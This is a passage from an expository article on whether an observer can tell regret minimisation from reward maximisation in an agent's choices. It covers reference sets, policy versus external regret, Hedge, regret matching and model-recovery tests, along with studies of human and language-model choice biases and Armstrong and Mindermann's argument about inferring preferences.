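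Van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can predict a Boltzmann agent's choices after someone removes an option. The prediction works because the agent's relative odds of taking two options don't depend on which other options are available. The result doesn't extend to a traveller who minimises random regret, because those odds fall from about 6:1 to 1:1 when one extreme option closes.

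Talebi explains, though, that a logit model in which tastes vary from person to person also violates IIA, so a shift in the odds does not prove regret. The compromise example is harder to explain by varying tastes, because the middle route's share rises from 50% to 75% when a third route opens. Anyone who ranks the middle route first out of three must also rank it above either extreme alone, so a population of utility maximisers with stable tastes could never choose it more often from the larger menu.

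### Options that are no longer available

So far, the reference set has been the same as the menu. Halpern and Leung (2015) separate the two in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, because an agent that makes several choices in a row may still compare its results with options it has already given up.

They illustrate this with a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both days. Suppose playing is worth 3 on the first day and 2 on the second. If the exam is hard, she gains 6 by studying on both days and loses 3 by never studying.

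| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Play on both days | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Under minimax regret, the student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops studying on both days from the reference set, the best remaining payoffs are 3 for a hard exam and 5 for an easy one. Her largest regret is then 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it in the reference set, her largest regrets are still 3 for studying and 4 for playing, so she studies.

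The student's objective is the same in both cases, and so is her menu on the second day. Suppose an observer knows everything except the penalty for never studying, which is really 3. If the student studies and the observer wrongly assumes that lost plans don't count, the observer will infer a penalty of at least 4. If the student plays and the observer wrongly assumes that they do count, the observer will infer a penalty of at most 2.

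Neither assumption is clearly better. Halpern and Leung note that researchers have usually left out lost plans without comment, and some philosophers and economists regard it as irrational to care about them. But an agent that ignores them can't always carry out its own plans. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, gives an example that also works with the corridors. When all three are available, an agent rejects C, intending to take B. Once C is gone, it takes A instead. Hayashi proves that an agent that considers only the options still available can be fully consistent over time only if its choices never depend on unchosen options.

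Halpern and Leung show that keeping the lost plans in the reference set prevents such reversals as long as the agent learns nothing new about the world. If the agent does learn something, their result requires further conditions on its beliefs.

The menu test can detect regret only if the agent's reference set changes with the menu. If the agent still compares its results with C after C has closed, A's largest regret remains 10 and B's remains 6, so the agent chooses B from both menus. The risk-averse utility function also explains both choices.

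### Choosing between menus

An agent that minimises expected regret makes the same choices from any menu as a reward maximiser. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver, 2008) shows that its choices *between* menus can still reveal that it is minimising regret.

In his example, a diner has to book a restaurant before knowing what she will feel like eating. It is equally likely that beef will be worth 4 to her and chicken 1, or that beef will be worth 2 and chicken 4. Her regret is *K* times the gap between the better dish on the menu and the one she ordered. She orders beef from a menu with both dishes, whatever the value of *K*, because it has the higher expected utility and the lower expected regret. Her expected regret is then *K*, since half the time the chicken would have been better by 2. The restaurant with both dishes is therefore worth 3 − *K* to her, while one that serves only beef is worth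 3.

A reward maximiser would be indifferent between the two restaurants. The diner would pay up to *K* to avoid the one that also serves chicken, so an observer can measure *K* from the most she is willing to pay. But people may also avoid a longer menu because they expect it to tempt them. Sarver rules this out by assuming that the diner will order the dish she would have committed to in advance, and an observer would need a reason to make the same assumption.

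### Comparisons in hindsight

When an observer uses hindsight regret to infer an objective, she chooses the reference set herself. Suppose a purchasing agent receives ten offers of the same item at different prices. It accepts eight, at an average price of 4.8, and refuses the other two, at an average of 5.8. The observer wants to know how much the agent values the item, and she assumes the agent has no regret.

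If the value of an item is *v*, the agent gained 8*v* − 38.4. Never accepting would have gained 0, so if that is the only alternative in the reference set, *v* must be at least 4.8. Always accepting would have gained 10*v* − 50. If that is the only alternative, the two refused items can't have been worth more than the 11.6 they would have cost, so *v* is at most 5.8. With both alternatives in the set, *v* lies between 4.8 and 5.8.

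Each alternative adds an inequality to the rationalisable set, so for a given limit on regret, a larger reference set can narrow the range of values or leave it empty, but can't widen it. Suppose the agent accepted prices of 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.4 and 6.0 and refused 5.6 and 6.0, and the reference set contains every rule of the form "accept any price up to this limit". With a price limit of 5.6, the agent would also have bought eight items, but for 38.0 instead of 38.4. Its regret is therefore at least 0.4, however much it values the item.

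| Reference set | Values consistent with no regret |
|---|---|
| Never accept | 4.8 or more |
| Always accept | 5.8 or less |
| Never accept, always accept | 4.8 to 5.8 |
| Every price limit | none |

If the observer keeps the last reference set and allows a total regret of 0.4, the possible values run from 5.6 to 6.0. Part of that range lies outside the one she got by assuming no regret relative to the two simple alternatives. The better reference set is the one that contains the strategies the agent could have learned to use, and she cannot tell from the prices which strategies those are.

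### When other agents react

The price example assumes that the offers would have been the same whatever the agent did. This is often false when the agent deals with others that respond to its behaviour. The observer then has to decide whether to count their responses.

*External regret*, the hindsight regret used so far, holds the other players' moves fixed, so it leaves out their reactions. *Policy regret* compares what the agent earned with what the best fixed strategy would have earned if the agent had used it from the beginning and the others had reacted to it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) argues that external regret is inadequate when opponents adapt.

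The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects in every round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) uses payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 1.0 for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose mutual defection gives each player 0.2. An agent that always cooperates plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat therefore cooperates in every round too, and the agent earns 60.

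To find the external regret, the observer holds the opponent's 100 cooperative moves fixed. Always defecting would then have earned 100, so the regret is 40. But tit-for-tat would have cooperated only in the first round against a defector, so always defecting would have earned 1.0 once and 0.2 in each of the other 99 rounds, a total of 20.8. If the reference set contains only constant cooperation and constant defection, the agent's policy regret is zero.

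These two measures lead to very different conclusions about the agent's objective. Suppose the observer knows the payoffs but suspects that the agent also places some value *b* on each act of cooperation. If she assumes that it has no external regret, *b* must be at least 0.4, so she concludes that the agent is altruistic. If she assumes that it has no policy regret, *b* can be anything above about −0.39, so the agent may be purely selfish or may even dislike cooperating.

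*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings, an agent with low external regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. The two kinds of regret don't conflict when the opponent is also a self-interested learner that uses a suitable algorithm. In that case, an agent with no external regret also has no policy regret, though the reverse need not hold.

Policy regret seems the more sensible standard when others react to what the agent does, but it is harder to use. To calculate external regret, an observer needs only the payoffs and a record of what the others did. To calculate policy regret, she must also know how they would have responded to a strategy they never saw.

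She also has less reason to assume that policy regret, which counts a partner's reactions, is small. Standard algorithms guarantee low external regret against any opponent. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) shows that no such guarantee is possible for policy regret unless one restricts the partner's strategies. In its example, an agent doesn't know which of two partners it has. The right strategy for either partner would earn 2, but no strategy can guarantee more than 1.5 against both. An agent with high policy regret may therefore have learned as well as any agent could.

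The same distinction matters for a single agent whose actions change its situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use policy regret for learners in tasks with several states. They compare the learner with a policy that starts again from the first state, because a different first step might have led to different states.

### How comparisons change what people learn

In the examples above, the agent knows the reward for each option. If an agent has to learn the rewards from experience, comparisons between options may affect it earlier, while it is estimating those rewards. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues tested this in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), using people who learned to choose between pairs of abstract symbols.

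In some pairs, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In others, the symbols lost 50 cents with the same probabilities. For half the pairs, participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose. For the rest, they also saw the other symbol's result. Afterwards, they chose between all possible pairs of symbols, including new combinations, without seeing any results.

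In the final test, participants chose the better losing symbol, worth −12.5 cents on average, more often than the worse winning symbol, worth 12.5 cents. This happened only with symbols for which they had seen the payoffs of both the chosen and the unchosen symbol during learning.

Habit alone doesn't explain the participants' preferences in the final test. They were used to choosing the losing symbol, since it was the better one in its pair, but they had chosen the best winning symbol about as often during learning and preferred it in the final test. Palminteri and colleagues found a better fit with a model in which people subtract the average value of a pair from each result before they learn from it. In the fitted model, the worse winning symbol had a final value of −4.8 cents and the better losing symbol +4.9 cents.

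Subtracting the same amount from the values of both symbols in a pair doesn't change which is better, for the same reason that minimising expected regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward. So once people have learned, their choices within the original pairs can't show whether they store absolute or relative values, but their choices in the new combinations can, because the amounts subtracted from the two symbols differ.

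Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, found that people also adjust for the size of the stakes. Their 60 participants learned about pairs of symbols, some with stakes of €1 and others with stakes of 10 cents. The better symbol in a 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and participants chose it 71% of the time it appeared in the final test. The worse symbol in a €1 pair was worth 25 cents on average, but they chose it only 41% of the time.

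A model that combined absolute and relative values explained participants' choices better than either kind of value alone. The main alternative was a model with an ordinary utility function, in which €1 is worth less than ten times as much as 10 cents. The two models fitted the learning data almost equally well. The combined model scored 180.5 and the utility model 180.2 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. In the final test, the combined model scored 106.9 and the utility model 117.9. An observer with data only from the learning stage would have had no reason to reject the utility model.

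Neither experiment shows that people minimise regret. The reference point in the first model is the average value of the pair, not the best result, and it affects what people learn rather than how they choose.

### Language models and the wording of results

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave a similar task to language models. The task had eight slot machines, grouped into four fixed pairs, with average payoffs from $15 to $36 in steps of $3. They told the model to win as much money as possible, and every prompt listed every earlier result, including those of the machines it had not chosen. After 20 rounds, the model chose one machine from each of the 28 possible pairs.

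GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its original pair over one that paid $3 more but had been the worse of its pair. Llama-2-70B showed little sign of this at first. Hayes and colleagues then reworded the list so that each line also stated how much more or less a machine had paid than its partner. The list already gave both payoffs, so this added no information, but both models became strongly biased towards machines that had been the better of their pair. In 30 runs, Llama-2-70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 machine only six times.

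The bias disappeared when the prompt asked the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing. For GPT-4 Turbo, it also largely disappeared when the results of each pair were on separate lines without round numbers. The instruction to maximise winnings was the same throughout. An observer who inferred the models' objectives from their choices would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on the format of the results.

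The same three researchers tested four models on five tasks in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024). Stating comparisons between the options explicitly raised the share of correct choices in the original groups from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it from 77.1% to 73.4% in the final test, which included new combinations. As in people, comparison made it easier to find the better option in a familiar group and harder to judge that option outside that group. The effect varied between models, and explicit comparisons didn't help GPT-4 on most of the original groups, where it was already close to perfect.

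Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are evidence that a trained agent can be biased this way, not that current ones are. The studies also don't show that the models anticipate regret, since a model that misjudges averages because the text draws attention to differences would behave the same way.

### Who fixes the reference set?

For hindsight regret, the observer can use any reference set, as long as she remembers that her conclusions depend on it. If the agent itself takes regret into account, she has to find out which reference set the agent uses. Sometimes an engineer has specified the set explicitly, as in the exponential-weights algorithm, which keeps a running total for each action on a fixed list. In the slot-machine experiments, the researchers influenced the set through the results they showed and how they arranged them. A network that has learned its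 own way of choosing may have no list for the observer to inspect.

An agent's choices give a little information about a hidden reference set. Suppose an agent that uses minimax regret can take only A or B, and the observer knows its payoffs. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the best payoffs in its reference set in layouts 1 and 2. The regrets are then *m*₁ − 8 and *m*₂ for A, and *m*₁ − 2 and *m*₂ − 4 for B. The agent picks the option whose larger regret is smaller, so it takes A when *m*₁ − *m*₂ is more than 2 and B when it is less. The difference is 4 when the set contains only A and B, and −2 when it also contains C.

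The observer can estimate *m*₁ − *m*₂ more precisely by testing corridors with other payoffs, provided the new corridors don't change the best payoffs. She can never find *m*₁ and *m*₂ separately, because adding the same amount to both raises every regret equally. She also can't find out which options are in the set, because the set affects regret only through the best payoff in each layout.

She knows even less if the agent's utility function is also unknown. An agent that takes B when only A and B are open might be risk-averse, or it might still be comparing its results with those it could have got from a corridor that closed long ago. If its reference set never changes, she can't find out which by opening and closing corridors it doesn't use. She would have to vary something else, such as how often each layout occurs, which minimax regret ignores.

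## Can behavioural data tell reward learning from regret minimisation?

Observing an agent while it is still learning provides extra evidence, because it shows how each result changes the agent's next choice. Two agents may reach the same policy in different ways, one by repeating choices that earned reward and the other by moving towards options that would have earned more. Watching them learn is sometimes enough to tell them apart, but one standard no-regret algorithm makes exactly the same choices as an ordinary reward learner at every step.

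### An exact overlap

Machine-learning researchers often call the exponential-weights algorithm *Hedge*. After *t* rounds, Hedge takes action *a* with probability proportional to

exp(η *U*(*a*))

where *U*(*a*) is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. This is the earlier formula, (1 + α)^*U*, with η = ln(1 + α).

Another learner estimates each action's value as its average payoff, *R̂*(*a*) = *U*(*a*)/*t*. It follows a Boltzmann policy, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(β *R̂*(*a*)). It sets β = η*t*, so its choices become less random with experience. Since β *R̂*(*a*) = η*t* × *U*(*a*)/*t* = η *U*(*a*), its choice probabilities are the same as Hedge's in every round.

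For example, suppose η is 0.1 and, after ten rounds, action 1 would have earned 7 in total and action 2 would have earned 4. Hedge takes action 1 with odds of exp(0.3) to 1, or probability 57%. The averaging learner has estimates of 0.7 and 0.4 and a β of 1, which also gives 57%. If the averages are still 0.7 and 0.4 after 100 rounds, the totals are 70 and 40, the averaging learner's β is 10, and both agents take action 1 with probability 95%.

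The overlap requires that the averaging learner count the payoffs of actions it didn't take and that its β grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With a fixed β, it would keep making mistakes and would not be a no-regret learner. An observer can detect that difference by checking whether the agent's choices become less random over time, but this shows only how decisive the agent becomes, not whether it works with rewards or regrets.

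One can also write Hedge in terms of regret. The agent's regret for not having always taken action *a* is *U*(*a*) minus what the agent earned. The amount it earned is the same for every action, so it cancels, and choosing in proportion to exp(η × regret) gives the same probabilities. A program could store total payoffs, average payoffs or total regrets, and an observer could not tell from its choices which one it stored.

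In *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, Melo (2025) extends the overlap well beyond Hedge. In Melo's model, the agent adds a random shock to each action's total past payoff and takes the action with the highest sum. This is the economists' random utility model, with past payoffs in place of known utilities. Melo proves that the agent's average regret tends to zero for a broad class of shock distributions. With Gumbel shocks, the algorithm is Hedge. The result also holds with a recency bias, so an agent that reacts more strongly to its latest results may still be a no-regret learner. Melo describes the agent's aim as minimising regret, although the algorithm records only payoffs.

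"No-regret" is therefore a guarantee about performance and "reward learning" is a mechanism, so one agent can have both. To identify the mechanism, an observer has to find out what information the agent uses and how.

### From received to foregone payoffs

A foregone payoff is what an option would have paid if the agent had chosen it. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, built a model in which one parameter sets how much these payoffs count. Each action *j* has an attraction *A*ⱼ, which the agent updates after every round:

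*N*(*t*) = ρ *N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*ⱼ(*t*) = ( φ *N*(*t* − 1) *A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼ *u*ⱼ(*t*) ) / *N*(*t*)

Here *u*ⱼ(*t*) is the reward action *j* gave, or would have given, in round *t*. The weight *w*ⱼ is 1 for the action the agent took and δ for every other action. *N* measures accumulated experience, and φ and ρ determine how fast old attractions and old experience fade, respectively. The agent takes action *j* with probability proportional to exp(β *A*ⱼ(*t*)).

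When δ is 0, the agent learns only from the payoffs it receives, which is pure reinforcement. When δ is 1, it learns as much from the payoffs it missed as from those it received. If δ and φ are 1, ρ is 0 and *N* starts at 1, the attractions are running totals, so the rule is Hedge.

If δ, φ and ρ are all 1 and *N* starts at 0, the attractions are averages, and the model describes a player who forms beliefs about an opponent. Suppose the opponent has played Left in 70% of rounds and the player expects this to continue. Each action's expected payoff is then 0.7 times its payoff against Left plus 0.3 times its payoff against Right, which is also what the action would have earned on average so far. Economists call this fictitious play, and Camerer and Ho treat a weighted version of it as a special case of their model. An observer can't tell from choices alone whether the player has a model of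 the opponent or only a list of averages.

Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of the data from three sets of experiments with people, and used the estimates to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were mostly around 0.5. They generally rejected both pure reinforcement and pure belief learning, although belief models did better in some games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

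An intermediate δ is hard to interpret if the observer doesn't know the agent's rewards. Suppose that in every round one of two corridors pays 1 and the other pays 0. An agent with a δ of 0.5 adds 1 to the attraction of the corridor it took if that corridor paid, and otherwise adds 0.5 to the attraction of the other one. A pure reinforcement learner with a reward of −0.5 for an empty corridor changes the difference between the two attractions by the same amount in each case. With two options, only this difference matters, so if their other parameters are equal, the two agents have the same choice probabilities after any history. The observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether the agent is neutral about empty corridors and takes account of what it missed, or dislikes empty corridors and ignores what it missed.

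The level of the rewards can also affect learning. Adding the same amount to every payoff never changes a settled policy in a single choice. But when δ is below 1, the agent counts the added amount in full for the action it took and only in part for the others, so it becomes more likely to repeat that action. An observer who knew δ could therefore learn something about the level of the rewards that can't be inferred from the settled policy.

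### Regret matching

Some algorithms do calculate regrets. In regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced, the agent starts from the action *j* that it took in the last round. For each alternative *k*, it looks back at all the rounds in which it took *j* and works out how much more *k* would have earned in those rounds. Its regret is

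*R*(*j*, *k*) = max( 0, (1/*t*) Σ (*u*(*k*) − *u*(*j*)) )

where the sum covers only the rounds in which it took *j*. The agent switches to *k* with probability *R*(*j*, *k*)/μ, and otherwise repeats *j*. The constant μ is large enough that the agent always has some chance of repeating itself.

Hedge gives every action some probability, whereas regret matching repeats its last action unless another would have done better, and never switches to one that would have done worse. A single switch to a worse action would therefore refute exact regret matching. However, Hart and Mas-Colell show that their convergence result still approximately holds if the agent occasionally acts at random, so a few such switches are only weak evidence against a noisy version of the rule.

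The theorem is that if every player in a repeated game uses regret matching, the frequencies of joint play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. These are patterns of play in which no player would gain by always replacing one particular action with another. A more elaborate version of regret matching guarantees small regret against players who follow other rules.

### Changing what the agent missed

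An experimenter can separate these mechanisms by changing the foregone payoffs while holding the received ones fixed. Trained agents suit this test better than people do, because an experimenter can run many copies from the same starting point. Suppose every copy takes corridor 1 and receives 2. Half the copies then learn that corridor 2 would have paid 1, and the other half learn that it would have paid 3. If δ is 0, both halves behave alike in the next round, but if δ is positive, the copies that missed a payoff of 3 are more likely than the others to take corridor 2.

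The observer can estimate δ by comparing the effects of foregone and received payoffs. In Camerer and Ho's model, one more unit of foregone payoff raises the log odds of corridor 2 by βδ/*N*, and one more unit of received payoff lowers them by β/*N*. Dividing the size of the first change by the size of the second gives δ, so she doesn't need to know β or *N*. If the observed changes are 0.2 and 0.4, δ is 0.5. She should vary both payoffs over the same range, in case the agent's reward isn't proportional to the amount shown.

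This experiment can also separate the two agents that respond differently to empty corridors. If both corridors yield a payoff of 1 in the same round, the agent with a δ of 0.5 widens the gap by only 0.5, while the reinforcement learner widens it by 1. The ambiguity arose because the received payoff always determined the foregone one.

A response to foregone payoffs isn't evidence that an agent minimises regret. Hedge and fictitious play both respond to them, because a payoff the agent missed is as informative about an action as one it received. An agent that doesn't respond to them may still be minimising regret. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts regret matching to a player that knows only its own actions and the payoffs it has received. This player can judge an alternative action only by the payoffs it received when it took that action,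 so showing it the foregone payoffs wouldn't change its behaviour. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the procedure can equally be described as reinforcement.

An experimenter could separate regret matching from Hedge by varying which actions the agent took while keeping the payoffs of every action the same. Suppose corridor 1 pays 1 in the first two rounds and 0 in the next two, while corridor 2 does the opposite. Agent X takes corridors 1, 1, 2 and 2, and agent Y takes corridors 2, 2, 1 and 2. Both have seen the same payoffs and both took corridor 2 last. The table shows how likely each agent is to switch to corridor 1 in the fifth round.

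| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 50% | 50% |
| Pure reinforcement (running totals, β = 1) | 50% | 27% |
| Regret matching (μ = 2.5) | 0% | 10% |

Hedge considers only the total reward each corridor would have given, and these totals are equal. Under pure reinforcement, Y tends to stay with corridor 2 because it has received 1 from that corridor and nothing from corridor 1. Under regret matching, Y has a reason to switch to corridor 1, because in the three rounds when it took corridor 2 it received 1 in total and would have received 2 from corridor 1. X took corridor 2 only when that corridor gave a reward, so X has no regret about taking it.

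A habit of repeating the last action could change all these percentages. But regret matching predicts that Y is more likely to leave than X, and the same habit in both agents wouldn't produce that difference if they otherwise followed Hedge or pure reinforcement. Comparing X with Y is therefore more informative than measuring the amount of inertia, which a reward learner with a habit could easily match.

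### Testing the tests

These examples assume that the agent follows one of the listed rules exactly and that the observer can design the task. In practice, researchers usually fit several models to an existing record of choices and select the one that fits best. They can test this procedure on simulated agents whose rule they know.

Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, tested four econometric methods of identifying how people learn in simple games. All four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data. Salmon's follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, describes the usual tests as having little power to reject incorrect models, and reports an experiment that collected other kinds of data to get round the problem. The results suggested that people change their decision rule as they play. If so, an observer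 who fits one rule to a whole session may be fitting data that several rules produced.

James and Reagle, in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, looked for the causes of the difficulty. They simulated bidders that follow Camerer and Ho's model with known parameters, and measured how much each parameter affects the bidders' attractions when the random draws stay the same. If changing δ hardly alters an agent's attractions in a particular task, its choices in that task contain little information about δ, however precise the theory of learning is.

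Model recovery is now a common check for this. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the choices of five mice over 14 sessions. The mice chose between two ports, one that gave water 75% of the time and one that never did. The ports swapped roles without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. The researchers simulated eight models with realistic parameters, fitted all eight to each simulated dataset, and counted how often their selection criterion picked the model that had produced the data.

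The procedure could distinguish families of models and reject the simplest reinforcement-learning model, but it was poor at distinguishing models within a family. It often confused a purely Bayesian model, in which the mouse infers which port is currently correct, with a hybrid that combines this inference with reward learning. It also confused several of the more complex reinforcement-learning models with one another.

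When fitted to the real mice, the Bayesian model scored about 537 points better than the simple reinforcement-learning model on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters. The hybrid scored about 531 points better than the simple model. Given the recovery test, we should not take the six-point difference as evidence for the Bayesian model over the hybrid.

A third model, which scored 362 points better than the simple one, is the closest to a regret account. When the chosen port gives no reward, the model raises the value of the other port. But the mice never saw what the other port would have given. A mouse that leaves after a failure might be responding to a missed reward, or it might have inferred that the ports have swapped. Qü and colleagues note that this kind of updating imitates Bayesian behaviour. They also recorded dopamine release in the mice's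 brains, and the Bayesian family of models matched those recordings better too, so the evidence for it includes more than the mice's choices.

Better experiments can make the models easier to tell apart. *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2018) studies a game in which only the first player knows which of two states the world is in. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 1, or let the second player choose between two risky options. The paper considers 400 combinations of the largest payoff and the probability of each state, and searches for the one where three models' predictions differ most. The designs that experts recommended were more expensive and less informative than the one found by this search.

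Equilibrium play best described the combined data from Balietti and colleagues' experiments, though not the data from every experiment. They then added a simple reinforcement-learning model, which did better than all three original models. Even a well-designed comparison can only rank the models it includes. Neither this comparison nor the one for the mice included a rule that tracks regret, so the results show how hard it is to separate mechanisms in general, but not how well regret matching would have done.

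### Low regret in language models

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Park, Liu and colleagues measured the regret of language models directly. They had the models make repeated decisions and, in the basic version, showed them after each round the loss that every option would have produced. The losses changed arbitrarily in some tests and followed a pattern in others. In a large share of cases, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner. The same happened in repeated games. But GPT-4 failed in some simple cases, and Park and colleagues say they don't aim to establish whether any particular model is a no-regret learner. No finite record could establish this, since the guarantee has to hold for every sequence of losses.

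To explain the low regret, they show that, under certain assumptions about the people who produced the training data, a language model trained to imitate those people would act like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each option's past total and picks the best. The agents in Melo's model choose the same way. The low regret would then come from noisy reward maximisation, and the models wouldn't need to represent regret.

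Park and colleagues also trained models with a loss that measures regret and needs no examples of correct actions. They prove that minimising this loss in a network with a single self-attention layer can produce follow-the-regularised-leader, an algorithm that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty that keeps the agent's choices spread out. Hedge is the version with an entropy-based penalty, so training on regret can produce an agent whose choices match those of a reward learner. An observer who knew that the training loss measured regret could not tell from that alone which description fits the trained agent.

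### Do language models' choices fit any utility model?

Another approach is to test whether reward maximisation can explain an agent's choices at all. In the most general random utility model, the agent draws a ranking of all the options each time it chooses, and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Each ranking can have any probability, as long as it doesn't depend on the menu. Adding an option can never make such an agent choose an existing option more often, so varying tastes could not explain the travellers' preference for the middle route.

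In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) asked two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose from menus of Apple Watches drawn from a set of 18. The 8,807 menus included every pair, every triple and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order.

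The test rejected every random utility model for both systems. Chang and colleagues also measured the distance between the observed choice frequencies and the nearest frequencies that a random utility model allows. It was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0). These distances combine thousands of menus, so they don't show how large the departure is in a typical choice. With over 17 million answers from each system, the test could detect quite small departures.

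The result rules out a fixed distribution of rankings, which covers agents that maximise reward with a wide range of tastes and noise. It doesn't show that the models minimise regret, because carelessness with long menus is also enough to fail the test, as are the biases towards options that did well in their original group. For example, suppose a model always picks the better of two watches but picks at random 30% of the time when it faces ten. The inferior watch's share then rises from 0% to 3%, which no random utility model allows.

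*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) appears at first to reach the opposite conclusion. It shows that when a language model answers with a single token (a unit of text, here the letter of an option), its choice exactly fits a random utility model. The language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and picks one by a Boltzmann policy, with the logits as the values and a temperature setting as the noise parameter.

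For a single prompt, however, the fit is guaranteed, because the logarithms of the probabilities can always serve as the utilities. The claim that a model has a stable utility function is meaningful only if the utilities stay consistent across prompts.

Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, all twelve consistently preferred it, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. But adding a third, clearly worse portfolio often changed the odds that a model would choose one of the original two over the other. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on an index of independence of irrelevant alternatives, where 1 means full compliance.

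Such shifts count against the Boltzmann formula with fixed utilities, but not against every random utility model, since varying tastes can also produce them. This is therefore a weaker test than Chang and colleagues'. The shifts are also poor evidence for minimax regret, which is unaffected by added options that are never the best, although random regret minimisation could produce some shift. The most likely cause is the models' sensitivity to position in the list. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a test of whether they treat two identical portfolios alike, which means they strongly favoured one position. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this sensitivity makes the odds unstable when the menu grows.

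If an agent passed every such test, several objectives would still be possible. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains this using the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function if and only if it satisfies a condition that, roughly, rules out cycles in the preferences the purchases reveal. Many different utility functions may fit the same purchases. Andrews adds that once a model satisfies the condition, no further test of the same data can show that it is irrational in this sense. A regret minimiser can also pass, for example if it minimises expected regret. The tests can therefore reject reward maximisation but can't confirm it.

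Neither Chang and colleagues nor Buchanan and Foster compare a utility rule with a regret rule on the same trained agent. Such a comparison would be most convincing on agents whose rule the experimenter had chosen. Buchanan and Foster have already trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a chosen level of risk aversion, and the models' choices closely matched the targets. An experimenter could train other copies to follow a regret rule, then test how often an observer can tell from a copy's behaviour which rule it was trained to follow.

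## What happens when the assumed decision rule is wrong or unknown?

An observer who can't tell which decision rule an agent follows can try to infer the rule and the objective together. Otherwise she has to assume a rule, and if the agent follows a different one, she may infer the wrong objective.

### Inferring the rule and the objective together

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls the decision rule a *planner*. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. The observer knows the agent's policy π in every state and looks for pairs (*p*, *R*) that satisfy *p*(*R*) = π. The paper is about inferring what people want, but its formal argument applies to any agent.

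If any planner is allowed, any reward function can fit the agent's behaviour. Let *p* be the planner that returns the observed policy π for every reward function. Then *p*(*R*) = π for any *R*. An agent that always walks to the door might want to reach it and plan well, want to avoid it and plan badly, or want something unrelated and walk there regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after similar theorems showing that no optimisation method works better than others without assumptions about the problem.

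Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, although it can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping when the observer knows the decision rule. Any planner *p* has an opposite, −*p*, which produces the policy for *R* that *p* would produce for −*R*. If *p* maximises reward, −*p* minimises it. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) therefore produces the same policy as (*p*, *R*) in every environment. In the task with the door and the detour, an agent could receive 1 for the detour and −1 for each step in room R, and try to minimise its reward. It would take the door when it was open and the detour when it was locked, as the original agent does.

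Anyone who has to act for the agent without knowing its planner can do badly. Suppose she must choose between two actions, each with a reward between −1 and 1. The action she picks may be worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. If she tosses a coin, her expected loss can still be 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy she follows, her regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

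### Does simplicity help?

An agent that plans perfectly to get as little as possible of what it likes seems contrived, so the observer might prefer the simplest pair of decision rule and objective that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They give three pairs that fit any deterministic policy π.

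| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It has no aims |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for everything else | It never makes a mistake |
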